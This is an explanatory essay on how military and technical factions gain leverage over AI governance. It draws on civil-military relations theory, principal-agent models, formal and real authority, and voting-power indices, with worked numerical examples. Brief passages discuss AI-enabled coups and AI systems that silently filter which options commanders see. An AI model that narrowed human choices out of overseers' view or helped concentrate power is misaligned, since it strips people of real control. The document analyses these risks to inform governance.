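# Limiting the power of any single military or technical faction over AI governance

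## What leverage over AI decisions is, and who holds it

AI governance is the set of rules and decisions that determine how people build advanced artificial intelligence, who uses it, and for what. A government cannot easily replace two of the groups involved if it quarrels with them. Armed forces use AI and command most of a country's means of violence. The engineers and executives of a few companies are among the few people who know how to build the most capable systems. This raises the questions of how either group could come to dominate decisions about AI, what restrains it, and whether spreading control among other people helps.

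Political scientists have long studied the military side of this question as civil-military relations. The technical side is newer, and writers on it have no common vocabulary. A *faction* is a group inside the armed forces, the government or an AI company that can act together for its own aims. It need not be a conspiracy, so a branch of the armed services could count, as could a circle of founders around a chief executive. *Leverage* is the ability to change or block a decision because others cannot easily do without the holder, overrule them, or check what they say.

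The "do without" part of that definition comes close to an old idea in sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and never to one of them alone, so that calling someone powerful means little until one adds over whom. He put the idea as an equation, Pab = Dba: the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B cares about the things A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere. (Emerson claimed only the direction of these effects. Their size, he thought, was for research to find out.)

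Suppose a defence ministry relies on one company's model to sort intelligence reports. The ministry's dependence grows with the value it places on sorted reports and shrinks with each rival model that would work as well. The company also depends on the ministry if it wants the contract and cannot find the revenue elsewhere. Emerson described four ways the weaker side can reduce the imbalance. It can place less value on what the stronger side provides, or find another source. It can give the stronger side a reason to value the relationship more, for instance by conferring status. Or it can cut off the stronger side's alternatives, usually through a coalition, as several governments might by agreeing on common terms for the same developer.

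### Five sources of leverage

Dependence takes different forms, and a remedy for one form may do nothing about another.

| Source of leverage | An AI example | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| A vote or veto | A company's board refuses to approve the release of a finished model | A rule that lets someone else override the refusal |
| Exclusive access to a capability | Only one company's model is good enough for a certain military task | A second supplier of similar quality |
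| Information others cannot check | A developer's own staff run the safety tests and report the results | Outside testers with full access |
| The threat to leave or refuse | Engineers say they will resign if their company takes a weapons contract | Replacements, human or machine |
| Force | Soldiers occupy a data centre and make its staff hand over a model | Other armed bodies, and the near certainty of punishment |

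The last entry follows Kohn's *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (1997), which names two counterweights that keep armies out of politics: other armed people in society, such as militias or police, and officers' knowledge that illegal acts will end in dismissal, trial or prison. Force fits Emerson's scheme, though a little awkwardly, because a government depends on its army not to turn on it and can't get that from anyone else.

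*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power differently, into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. Most of these roughly match entries in the table (authoritative power with votes, epistemic power with information, physical power with force). The table lacks an equivalent for narrative power, and this is a real gap because a faction that shapes what the public believes may get its way even if nobody needs it for anything. The article also treats some AI systems as actors in their own right, because other actors must arrange their behaviour around them and cannot easily bypass them. Even readers who reject that view can use the article's observation that removing an AI system becomes very disruptive once an organisation has redesigned its procedures around it. Whoever maintains the system then has more leverage than on the day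 of the sale, even if the contract has not changed.

*Dispersal* means dividing votes, access, knowledge or physical control among several holders so that none can act alone. Its effect on leverage depends on the arrangement. A ministry that can buy from any of three companies can do without any one of them, so each company loses leverage. But when a release needs the consent of three committees, more people have leverage because each committee can block it.

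### The decisions at stake, and who holds what in late 2026

The decisions come down to four:

- whether to train a model, and whether to release it;
- who may use it, and for what purposes;
- what its developer and its users must disclose, and to whom;
- who can stop training or use once it has begun.

Leverage over one kind of AI decision does not necessarily extend to others. A general may decide how a unit uses a model but have no say in how the model's developer trains the next one.

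The leading developers named below are American, so leverage over AI decisions is held largely by the US government and a few companies. *Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, have the most leverage over training and release. They also write the terms of use and see the test results before anyone else. In September 2026 six AI companies, most of them frontier developers, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so it gives nobody a legal power to overrule the companies. The companies have since accepted deadlines, including 31 December 2026 for an external auditor, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

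Defence and intelligence departments decide how their own people use AI and what runs on classified networks, where few outsiders can look. They are also large customers with a choice of suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to bring AI onto its classified networks, and said it was building an architecture that would prevent dependence on one vendor (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). This procurement policy is an example of Emerson's search for another source. But the eight companies are not all substitutes for one another. Oracle, for example, mainly provides databases and cloud computing, and cannot replace a company that trains frontier models. Where the policy works, it spreads leverage among the suppliers and increases the leverage of the Pentagon as the single buyer.

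A head of government can set policy for those departments with a signature. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and replaced an earlier national security memorandum and its guidance. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, lists accountability among the new memorandum's four pillars, with a ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance. The limits in such a document bind the agencies, but the same president or a later one can rewrite them.

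Legislatures control money and statutes. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 contained its first dedicated line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The line covers drones, other uncrewed vehicles and software, with only $200 million specifically for AI and automation. Congress can also restrict a president's military decisions when enough members want to. The defence act of December 2025 forbids the administration to keep fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days, according to AFP's *Trump signs $900 bn defense policy bill into law* (2025). The same kind of statute could set limits on military AI.

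Congress looks weaker on access to information. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work, and to work with the White House on the request, according to a news item that ran beside Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. If Congress questioned AI suppliers to check what a department says about them, the White House would then be involved.

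Courts can void an executive decision or let it stand, but only after someone sues. In 2026, one American court voided a decision and another let one stand in the Pentagon's dispute with the developer Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

Legislatures and courts are examples of a *civilian constituency*, a group outside the armed forces and the AI companies with its own base and interests. Unions, universities and the general public are others, and most of their leverage is indirect. In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, Brooks writes that politicians tend to neglect oversight of armies unless the public presses them. Consultation is much weaker. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that this federal task force, announced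 in October 2026, is to coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Such engagement gives these groups a hearing but does not by itself give them any of the five sources of leverage.

### Civilian control and dispersed control

*Civilian control* is the rule that accountable civilian authorities, not officers, decide on policy and the use of force. In its full form, according to Kohn, officials outside the professional armed forces make or approve every government decision, and officers decide only what civilians have delegated to them. No country fully achieves this, so Kohn calls civilian control a process and measures it by the relative influence of officers and civilians on actual decisions. Brooks adds that the process needs civilians who know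 enough about military affairs to scrutinise them. Civilian control can also weaken without any disobedience, because elected governments sometimes voluntarily hand their authority to officers. *Erosion by Deference* (2021) examines this puzzle.

A society creates an army for protection, but the army could use the same strength against the society. Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* describes this danger, drawing on the work of the political scientist Peter Feaver. It says that obedience to civilian authority is part of the solution and works the same way in a democracy and in a dictatorship. Defense One's *The Real Problem With 'Politicizing the Military'* (2020) likewise holds that civilian control can exist under any form of government, and calls it the minimum for a healthy civil-military relationship. In Kohn's words, a country "may have civilian control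 of the military without democracy", but it cannot have democracy without civilian control.

Civilian control restrains officers but not the civilian leader who commands them, and a perfectly obedient army is more useful to a leader who means to break the law. Whether control is civilian depends on who decides, while whether it is dispersed depends on how many people must agree. A party chief with an obedient army has civilian control, but no one else has to agree to his decisions. Power can also be dispersed without any civilian control, as in a junta where the heads of the army, navy and air force each hold a veto.

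American AI policy in late 2026 shows that civilian control does not necessarily disperse power. The Super Intelligence Force has four leaders, all in civilian posts: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. The Pentagon's own AI office also reports to the technology officer, Emil Michael, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Every line of authority runs to the president, so any check on him has to come from Congress, the courts or the companies.

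The older idea has a further gap when applied to the companies, whose executives are already civilians. If "civilian" meant only "not in uniform", a chief executive who alone decided how an army could use AI would satisfy the rule. The definition needs the word *accountable* to exclude executives who answer to investors or to a board they can influence.

Writers disagree about whether military officers should act as a check on a dangerous civilian leader. An essay in War on the Rocks describes General Mark Milley, the senior military adviser to President Trump in his first term, as facing a dilemma: obedience might have betrayed his oath to the constitution, and disobedience would have damaged civilian supremacy. Kori Schake, who directs foreign and defence policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the answer is clear. She argues that courts and the legislature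 should check the executive, that the remedy for a lawful but corrosive order is to make it unlawful, and that the military should stay inert. Her position is attractive, but it assumes that courts and legislatures have enough leverage to do this. If they don't, an inert military leaves the executive unchecked. And if AI systems came to do the work of soldiers and officials, as writers on AI-enabled coups fear, there might be no officers left in a position to refuse.

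Dispersing authority can also weaken civilian control of the military. Kohn wants the military to answer to the whole structure of government, including the legislature, but warns that officers can learn to play civilian authorities off against one another. The political scientist Huntington went further in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, arguing that the American Constitution obstructed civilian control in the twentieth century, even though its framers cared about civil supremacy. Few issues clearly set civilians against officers, as *Civilian Control of the Military* observes, and coalitions of civilians and officers often oppose other such coalitions. A proposal that promises both dispersal and civilian control should therefore explain how it avoids this trade-off.

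The phrase "human control of AI" needs similar care. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it is relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a president may firmly control a military AI system that Congress has no practical way to influence.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

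Theory and formal models show what is possible. A proof that a sole supplier can extract concessions from its buyer applies wherever its assumptions are true, but it doesn't show how often they are. Scenario analysis works the same way with looser assumptions. For example, it might trace what would follow if machines could replace most of an army.

Statistics can show that two things occur together without showing why. If coups turned out to be rarer in countries with several rival armed forces, the rivalry might be deterring plotters. But rulers who fear a coup may also be the ones who divide their armies, so these countries may have been at higher risk to begin with, which would hide part of any benefit. Coup counts alone cannot separate the two effects. Surveys are even more limited, because what people tell an interviewer about trusting generals may differ from what they would accept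 in a crisis.

Historical cases show how leverage works, including who refused, what they could threaten, and who gave way. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because historians mostly write about the occasions when something did. Evidence from AI governance itself is the most direct but also the most limited. It covers only a few years, and much of it comes from companies and departments with a stake in how events are described. Claims supported only by theory remain possibilities, and the claims that deserve the most confidence also fit a statistical pattern and a documented case.

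All of these share a difficulty. Emerson defined power as a potential, which becomes visible only when one side demands something that the other resists. A year without an open quarrel between a ministry and its AI supplier could therefore mean that the supplier had no leverage, or that the ministry needed the supplier so badly that it never asked for anything the supplier might refuse.

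## Theory of delegation: why officers and experts gain power over those who appoint them

A ministry that never overrules its AI supplier may be satisfied, or it may not know enough to object. Theories of delegation help to distinguish these situations. They describe a *principal*, who hands over a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. A defence minister is the principal of the generals and of any AI company whose model the minister buys. The minister has the formal power to overrule both. Scholars disagree about what makes agents obey, and therefore about what to do when they don't.

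### Obedience as a professional ethic

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) centres on a bargain between civilians and officers. Civilians decide when and why to use force. Officers plan and run the operations, stay out of politics, and in return get autonomy within their own sphere. Huntington called this *objective control*. He expected officers who specialised in the "management of violence" to lose interest in politics, which would make the army politically weak but keep it strong in war. He wrote that such officers would obey "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority" (quoted in Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State*).

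The opposite approach, *subjective control*, makes the military more like the society it serves, and Huntington thought it the worst case. Canada looks like a counterexample. Kasurak (2020) reports in *Huntington in Canada* that the Canadian armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963, while politicians and the country have largely ignored their demands. Canada has had no military takeover, so objective control can't be the only way to keep a military obedient.

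A deeper problem with objective control is that it is nearly circular. Brooks points out in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that Huntington measured professionalism by the absence of political behaviour, which is also what professionalism is supposed to produce. An army that meddles in politics then counts as unprofessional, so no case could refute the theory. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, suggests avoiding this problem by treating obedience as something officers give in exchange for autonomy. That works, but it changes the theory from one about ethics to one about incentives.

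Huntington made one testable prediction, that the United States could get through the Cold War only by giving up liberal values for conservative ones. Peter Feaver later replied that American society had grown more individualistic over those decades, and the country had come through anyway. Atkinson (2023) finds a paradox in the same part of the book, in which Huntington starts by asking officers to obey any lawful civilian government and ends by hoping that civilians will adopt military values.

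The theory has also influenced officers themselves. Brooks argues that officers who consider themselves apolitical by definition may not notice the political effects of their actions. According to an Ashbrook Center essay (2007), many have even read Huntington as giving them a right to insist that civilians heed their advice. Brooks cites two surveys that asked veterans who had held senior posts whether an officer should leave the service in protest at an "unwise" order. 28 percent agreed in the late 1990s and 63 percent in 2013. Such a resignation can rouse enough public opposition to stop a president from pursuing a policy, so it is a form of leverage even when the officer sees it as a matter of conscience.

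Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, gave up the clean separation between officers and politics in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought that war and peace were becoming hard to tell apart and that armies increasingly did the work of a constabulary. Officers therefore had to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served. Janowitz still wanted them to avoid party politics, and he relied on education and a sense of military honour to keep them out of it. Feaver objects that this gives civilians no new way to control an army from day to day. Like Huntington, Janowitz depends on officers wanting to submit, but an officer who shares a minister's values may still want a larger budget than the minister will give.

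Brooks assigns responsibility more widely, describing what officers, politicians and the public owe one another. Officers should give candid advice without trimming it to suit a leader's known wishes or insisting that it prevail. Politicians must ask for views they would rather not hear and take part in strategic decisions themselves, and the public must press them to do so. These duties are sensible, but each depends on someone else to enforce it.

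### Obedience as a calculation

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) assumes that officers have aims of their own. They care about honour, which policies civilians choose, and being left alone. Feaver calls doing what civilians want *working* and doing anything else *shirking*, even if the officers work hard at it. *Agency Theory* compares the danger to taking a car to a mechanic. The owner can't judge which repairs the car needs, and the mechanic earns more from the expensive ones. A general who dislikes a proposed mission can similarly overstate the threat or the number of troops it would take.

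The reasoning runs in steps. Civilians and officers want different things, so officers have something to gain from going their own way. Civilians choose how closely to watch, which costs time and money. Officers then estimate how likely civilians are to find out, and how likely they are to punish what they find. A simplified version of this reasoning fits in one inequality. An agent complies when

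*gain from deviating < chance of detection and punishment × penalty*

Suppose a general would gain 10 from quietly running an operation his own way, and would lose 40 if civilians caught and punished him. He complies only if the chance of that exceeds 10/40, or 25%. (This assumes that he keeps the gain even when caught. If he loses it, the threshold falls to 20%.)

Most economic theories of delegation had treated punishment as automatic once the principal detects a deviation. Feaver thought this was wrong for armies, so the chance of punishment depends on both the chance that civilians discover a deviation and the chance that they punish it once they have. Suppose a general gains 10 by deviating and the penalty is 40, so that the general complies only if the chance of punishment is above 25%. If civilians have a 50% chance of discovering the deviation and an 80% chance of then punishing it,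 the combined chance is 40%, the expected penalty is 16, and the general complies. If the operation moves to a classified programme that few people can see, and the chance of discovery falls to 25%, the combined chance drops to 20% and the expected penalty to 8, so the general deviates. Civilians would have to raise the penalty above 50 to restore compliance.

Dependence on the agent also lowers the expected penalty, because it makes civilians less willing to punish. If they are certain to discover the deviation but need the general so badly that they would punish him only one time in five, the expected penalty is again 8. More inspectors would not raise it, since discovery is already certain. A ministry that buys AI may therefore need both an audit, to detect deviations, and a second supplier, so that it depends less on the first and is more willing to punish it.

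Feaver lists many ways to monitor an agent. Some rely on what he calls fire alarms, which are third parties with their own reasons to complain, such as the press, think tanks or a rival branch of the armed services. Others are police patrols, which are audits and hearings that civilians start. Secrecy mostly disables fire alarms because it hides problems from the outsiders who would report them. That leaves police patrols, which are more intrusive and need inspectors with security clearances. Punishments range from budget cuts and forced retirement at a lower rank to court martial.

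Because the army has the guns, civilians can punish officers only if the officers accept punishment. Feaver concedes that this acceptance is a norm, which exists in the United States but not everywhere. Officers must therefore hold some of Huntington's ethic before the calculation can start. *Agency Theory* argues that outsiders can punish officers when a weak government cannot. Southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 over a suspected coup, and the African Union revoked Mauritania's membership after a coup in 2005. But according to the article, revoking Mauritania's membership did not reverse the coup, so outside punishment is possible but not reliable.

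Feaver also holds that in a democracy, "civilians have the right to be wrong." His definition of shirking follows from this, so an officer who averts a disaster by disobeying has shirked. The inequality applies equally when a leader is planning a *self-coup*, an illegal extension of power by someone already in office.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Agents can often get their way without disobeying. In 2009 President Obama ordered a review of strategy in Afghanistan, and top commanders pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign with more troops. Accounts that Brooks draws on in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* suggest that the commanders played down the campaign's political limits and showed little interest in options that might have served Obama's goal better. Obama had every right to refuse, but that right is of little use to a president who sees only one option in detail.

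*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this situation by distinguishing *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In the model, a principal has formal authority over which of several projects to carry out, if any. The projects look identical at first, and neither the principal nor the agent wants to pick blindly, because at least one project would be very bad for each of them. Both then put effort into learning more. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Otherwise, they learn nothing.

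Suppose the principal is informed with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

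Suppose a ministry must decide how to use a new AI model, and the developer understands the choices 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9). If the ministry's own staff understand them 20% of the time, the developer in effect decides with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the ministry hires enough specialists to raise that 20% to 60%, the probability falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, even though the ministry's legal powers haven't changed.

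This is the main theoretical argument for in-house government expertise, but Aghion and Tirole add that an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so raising *E* lowers *e*. Whether the ministry still gains depends on how far its interests overlap with the developer's. In the table below, the ministry's best outcome is worth 1, and "overlap" is the average value to the ministry of the developer's favourite project. The numbers are illustrative and leave out the cost of the specialists.

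| Ministry informed (*E*) | Developer informed (*e*) | Developer decides | Result for ministry, overlap 0.5 | Result for ministry, overlap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the developer has halved its effort in response to the ministry's new staff. The ministry still gains if their interests diverge (0.69 against 0.56) but loses if they nearly coincide (0.76 against 0.85). The ministry's own expertise therefore helps it most on questions where the two sides want different things, such as whether a model is safe enough to use or how long a contract should last. Where they agree, the ministry might do better to leave the developer alone.

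A government can't get this expertise just by putting civilians in charge. Brooks describes research by Anit Mukherjee on India, where civil servants firmly control the military but often discount what officers know, and procurement and planning have suffered. Brooks also notes that civilians lack the structured education that officers receive throughout their careers. In the United States, congressional defence committee staff are sometimes overburdened or short of expertise. New technology widens the gap between civilians and officers. Huntington observed in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963) that technology had made the officer's work more complex, and that the strategy of deterrence required new methods of civilian control.

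Even a well-staffed ministry can lose real authority if it has too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Aghion and Tirole add a cause that matters for proposals to disperse power: multiple superiors. If several ministries share oversight of an agent, each gets only part of the benefit from investigating, and requiring them all to agree before they intervene makes intervention harder still. The agent then gains freedom from an arrangement meant to restrain it. Dispersing oversight this way needs at least one overseer with enough at stake to investigate.

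The ministry may not be able to rely on the developer to explain the options. In the model, an agent under a principal's formal authority shares what he knows only if he does better when the principal chooses than when he has real authority himself. With *e* at 0.9, the agent would share only if the principal's favourite project were worth more than 90% as much to him as his own favourite. A well-informed developer therefore has good reason to withhold information from the ministry unless their interests match almost perfectly. An agent with formal authority doesn't have this reason to withhold information, because the principal can't use it to overrule him. So a government that takes formal control of AI decisions should expect less voluntary disclosure, and would need either a legal duty to disclose or tests of its own.

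The appointing body, or principal, can also refuse to approve anything without proof. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one project would seriously harm the principal, so she withholds approval until the agent shows her that the proposal isn't that project. This works only with what they call hard information, which the principal can verify. A safety report is hard information for an office that can rerun the tests, but only a recommendation for one that can't.

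Or the principal can let the agent act and keep the power to stop him later, as a legislature does with a president it can impeach. Stopping him does some harm too, so she will do it only when letting him continue would do more. With AI, this threshold may rise over time. If staff redesign their procedures around a system, as the previous section described, stopping it becomes more disruptive each year, and the ministry will tolerate decisions it would have reversed at the start.

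### Engineers without an oath

AI engineers fit Huntington's theory badly. He and Janowitz defined a profession by expertise, responsibility and a corporate identity. Engineers at AI companies have the expertise, but they swear no oath to a constitution and have no professional body that could expel them. If a government offered them autonomy in return for political neutrality, nobody could guarantee that they would stay neutral. The government would also struggle to separate technical decisions from policy, because choosing which requests a military model refuses is both. Janowitz's idea of shared values applies a little better, since engineers already live in civilian society, but the values they absorb there may differ from those of the elected government.

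Feaver's calculation still applies to engineers, but with different numbers. An officer who deviates risks rank, pension and freedom, while an engineer mostly risks her job and may find another within weeks if skilled people are scarce. If punishment would lose her 5 and deviating would gain her 10, she will deviate even when she is certain to be caught and punished. Only the company can discipline her, so the government has to act through the company. It can penalize the company as a customer or a regulator, but it will hesitate to do so if it can't replace the company.

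Private military companies are perhaps a closer match to AI suppliers than armies are, because they too work for a state from outside its chain of command. Fahn and Hadjer (2014) model a state that can itself carry out a task during a foreign intervention, hire such a company, or leave the task undone. They find that hiring can be the best choice even when the state expects the company to do a worse job than its own forces would. So a government may have good reasons to buy AI other than the supplier's superior skill. The in-house expertise that matters here is the ability to judge a model, which takes far fewer people than building one.

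Engineers can also quit, which soldiers generally can't do at will. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model because the principal never makes a choice that would leave the agent worse off than doing nothing. They note that it enters naturally once the principal's favourite project might impose a serious loss on the agent, as weapons work would on an engineer who objects to it. They also think contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. Unlike shirking, quitting is open and ends the engineer's access. It gives the engineer leverage only if the employer can't easily fill the post.

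Whether this leverage is dangerous depends on whom it is used against. Feaver's right to be wrong belongs to civilians who answer to voters, not to a chief executive, so an engineer who refuses a chief executive's order does not violate civilian control. Engineers who refused to help with a self-coup would be resisting it when courts and legislatures might be too slow to act. But the same engineers could block a lawful policy that most voters support, and their position does not make them accountable for doing so.

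### Systems that select what commanders see

An AI system that sorts intelligence or ranks plans of attack does some of the work that staff officers did in the Afghanistan review. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that systems on the Pentagon's networks increasingly determine which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach commanders. A commander then makes judgments from a filtered selection without seeing what was left out. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, concludes that power increasingly comes from being able to structure other people's choices. She adds that faster decisions give politicians fewer chances to intervene. Both essays are arguments by researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University, and neither includes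 measurements of how much any system filters out.

The mechanism is still plausible, and Aghion and Tirole's model shows why it would be hard to notice. In that model, an informed principal learns about every project. Suppose instead that a system considers twenty plans and shows a commander three. She can understand those three perfectly, choose freely among them, and believe she is fully informed, yet never learn that she would have preferred one of the other seventeen. Time pressure makes this worse because it leaves her less chance to look into what the system left out.

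Human staff filter information too, but a president who distrusts one general can question another. A command could similarly check an AI system by running a second one from a different supplier on the same data, or by having its own analysts regularly review a sample of what the first system rejected. A ministry or legislature could also use its own models to check plans that its staff would otherwise have no time to read. Whether AI raises or lowers *E* therefore depends a good deal on who controls the system and whether anyone has an independent one.

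The National Defense University researchers propose other remedies. Annett wants designers to build legal and ethical limits into a system's objectives, interface and escalation thresholds, arguing that the limits would work faster there than occasional outside review. They probably would, but the engineers who build the filter would then also control the limits. In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) argue that only systems that give clear, explainable reasons for their actions should be eligible for combat use. An explanation helps if the commander can check it against the underlying data. Otherwise it is soft information, and she has no more reason to trust it than to trust the recommendation.

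Annett and Giordano also want the commander to remain responsible for AI-influenced decisions. This keeps a human accountable, but it fits poorly with Feaver's inequality. Penalties can't influence software, and they influence people only if they fall on those who made the choice. Under this rule the commander is penalized for a bad decision, while whoever set the ranking, perhaps an engineer at the supplier or an official in the Pentagon's AI office, may not be.

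## Formal models of shared control: votes, vetoes and replaceable suppliers

A government that can't watch or punish an agent well enough can instead require that nobody decides alone. James Madison made the classic argument for this in *The Federalist 10* (1787), while defending the proposed American constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the lasting interests of the community. A branch of the army with harmless aims would not count under this definition. He argued that governments could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions, so he looked for ways to control its effects.

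Minority factions worried Madison less, because the majority can vote them down. Such a faction "may clog the administration, it may convulse the society", but it can't turn its aims into law. His remedy for majority factions was a large republic, which contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a harmful motive. If it does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He added that people with dishonourable purposes trust one another less when they need more people to agree.

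Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 51* that each department of government should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on them for their pay. He thought officials also need personal motives to defend their own department's powers. Because the legislature tends to dominate a republic, he wanted to divide it into two chambers elected in different ways. He was wary of giving the president an absolute veto because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

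Madison relied on voting to control minority factions, which is a problem when the minority is an army or an AI developer. A legislature can ban the release of a model over the developer's objections, but voting alone won't reveal the developer's test results or replace its engineers if they stop work. So a minority that can "clog the administration" may have all the leverage it needs. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues nevertheless draw on separated powers and federalism for AI, proposing checks among the public, the state, companies and AI systems. Arguments like theirs and Madison's give the direction of an effect but not its size, and simple calculations sometimes show that the effect runs the opposite way.

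### Votes are not the same as power

*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017), a survey of the field, begins with a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal and none can do so alone, so all three have equal power despite their unequal shares. A member can even have a vote but no power, as Luxembourg did in the early European Economic Community. Proposals needed 12 votes and every other country had an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change a result (Numbers and Shapes, *Voting power*).

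Two indices measure this kind of power. The *Banzhaf index* counts *swings*, which are the combinations of other members' votes that fall short of the required total (the *quota*) but reach it once the member joins. With *n* members, the others can combine in 2^(*n*−1) ways, so

*Banzhaf index = the member's swings ÷ 2^(n−1)*

A member's Banzhaf index is the probability that their vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. Dividing a member's swings, the cases in which their vote is decisive, by the total swings of all members gives a share of power, though Napel warns that this share can no longer be read as a probability. John Banzhaf used the index in 1965 to argue that the weighted votes on a county board in New York State were unfair, according to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*.

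If members declare their support one at a time, the member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is *pivotal*. A member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the fraction of all possible orders in which he or she is pivotal. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, wanted a way to find biases in voting rules that the rules' designers had neither intended nor suspected.

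On a hypothetical council that rules on military uses of AI, the defence ministry has 4 votes, the science ministry has 2, and a regulator, a union federation and a university body have 1 each. A proposal needs 5 of the 9 votes. The other four members can split for and against a proposal in 16 ways, and in 14 of them the defence ministry has a swing, meaning its votes decide the outcome. The exceptions are when none of the others supports the proposal, because 4 votes are too few, and when all of them do, because their 5 votes are enough. The science ministry has only 2 swings, one when the defence ministry is the only other supporter and one when the three smallest members are. Each of the smallest members also has 2.

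| Member | Share of votes | Swings, quota 5 | Swings, quota 6 | Shapley–Shubik, quota 5 | Shapley–Shubik, quota 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry (4 votes) | 44% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 12 of 22 (55%) | 60% | 65% |
| Science ministry (2 votes) | 22% | 2 of 22 (9%) | 4 of 22 (18%) | 10% | 15% |
| Each one-vote member | 11% | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 10% | 7% |

The defence ministry has 44% of the votes, but if a decision needs 5 votes to pass, it has 64% of the voting power, and the science ministry's second vote gives that ministry no extra power.

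The other members might try to fix this by raising the quota to 6. The defence ministry could then no longer win with just one of the smallest members, so it would lose three swings. But it would gain a veto, because the others have only 5 votes between them, and this would add one swing, for a total of 12. Its Banzhaf share would fall, but its Shapley–Shubik share would rise because the ministry is the last to declare in a fifth of all orders and would be pivotal in every one of them under the new quota.

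Separating the power to approve from the power to block explains the disagreement. If the other members vote by coin toss, a proposal that the defence ministry supports passes 94% of the time with a quota of 5 and 75% of the time with a quota of 6. A proposal that it opposes fails 94% of the time with a quota of 5 and always fails with a quota of 6. The effect of raising the quota therefore depends on what happens when the council does nothing. The higher quota restrains the ministry if the military needs the council's approval for each new use of AI, but lets the ministry block any restriction if the military may use AI as it likes until the council restricts it.

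Napel suggests using the Banzhaf index for yes-or-no votes on proposals from outside the voting body, and the Shapley–Shubik index where members bargain over a proposal's content. The Banzhaf index suits a vote on whether to release a finished model fairly well, but the Shapley–Shubik index is better for negotiations over the terms of the model's use, because a member whose support comes last can demand concessions.

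Shapley and Shubik also noticed that when several bodies must all approve a decision, making it easier for one body's members to block its approval increases that body's share of the power. For example, suppose a deployment needs the consent of a defence minister and a three-person safety board. If the board decides by majority, the minister and the board each have 50% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index. If the board must be unanimous, the minister's share drops to 25% and the board's rises to 75%.

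Dividing the strongest body, as Madison suggested, reduces its power in this kind of calculation. If the defence ministry on the nine-vote council became two independent ministries with 2 votes each, and the quota stayed at 5, their combined power would fall from 60% or more to 47% on either index, close to their 44% of the votes. The science ministry would still have 2 votes, but its power would rise to 23%. If one minister could give orders to both defence ministries, however, they would vote as one and the division would have no effect.

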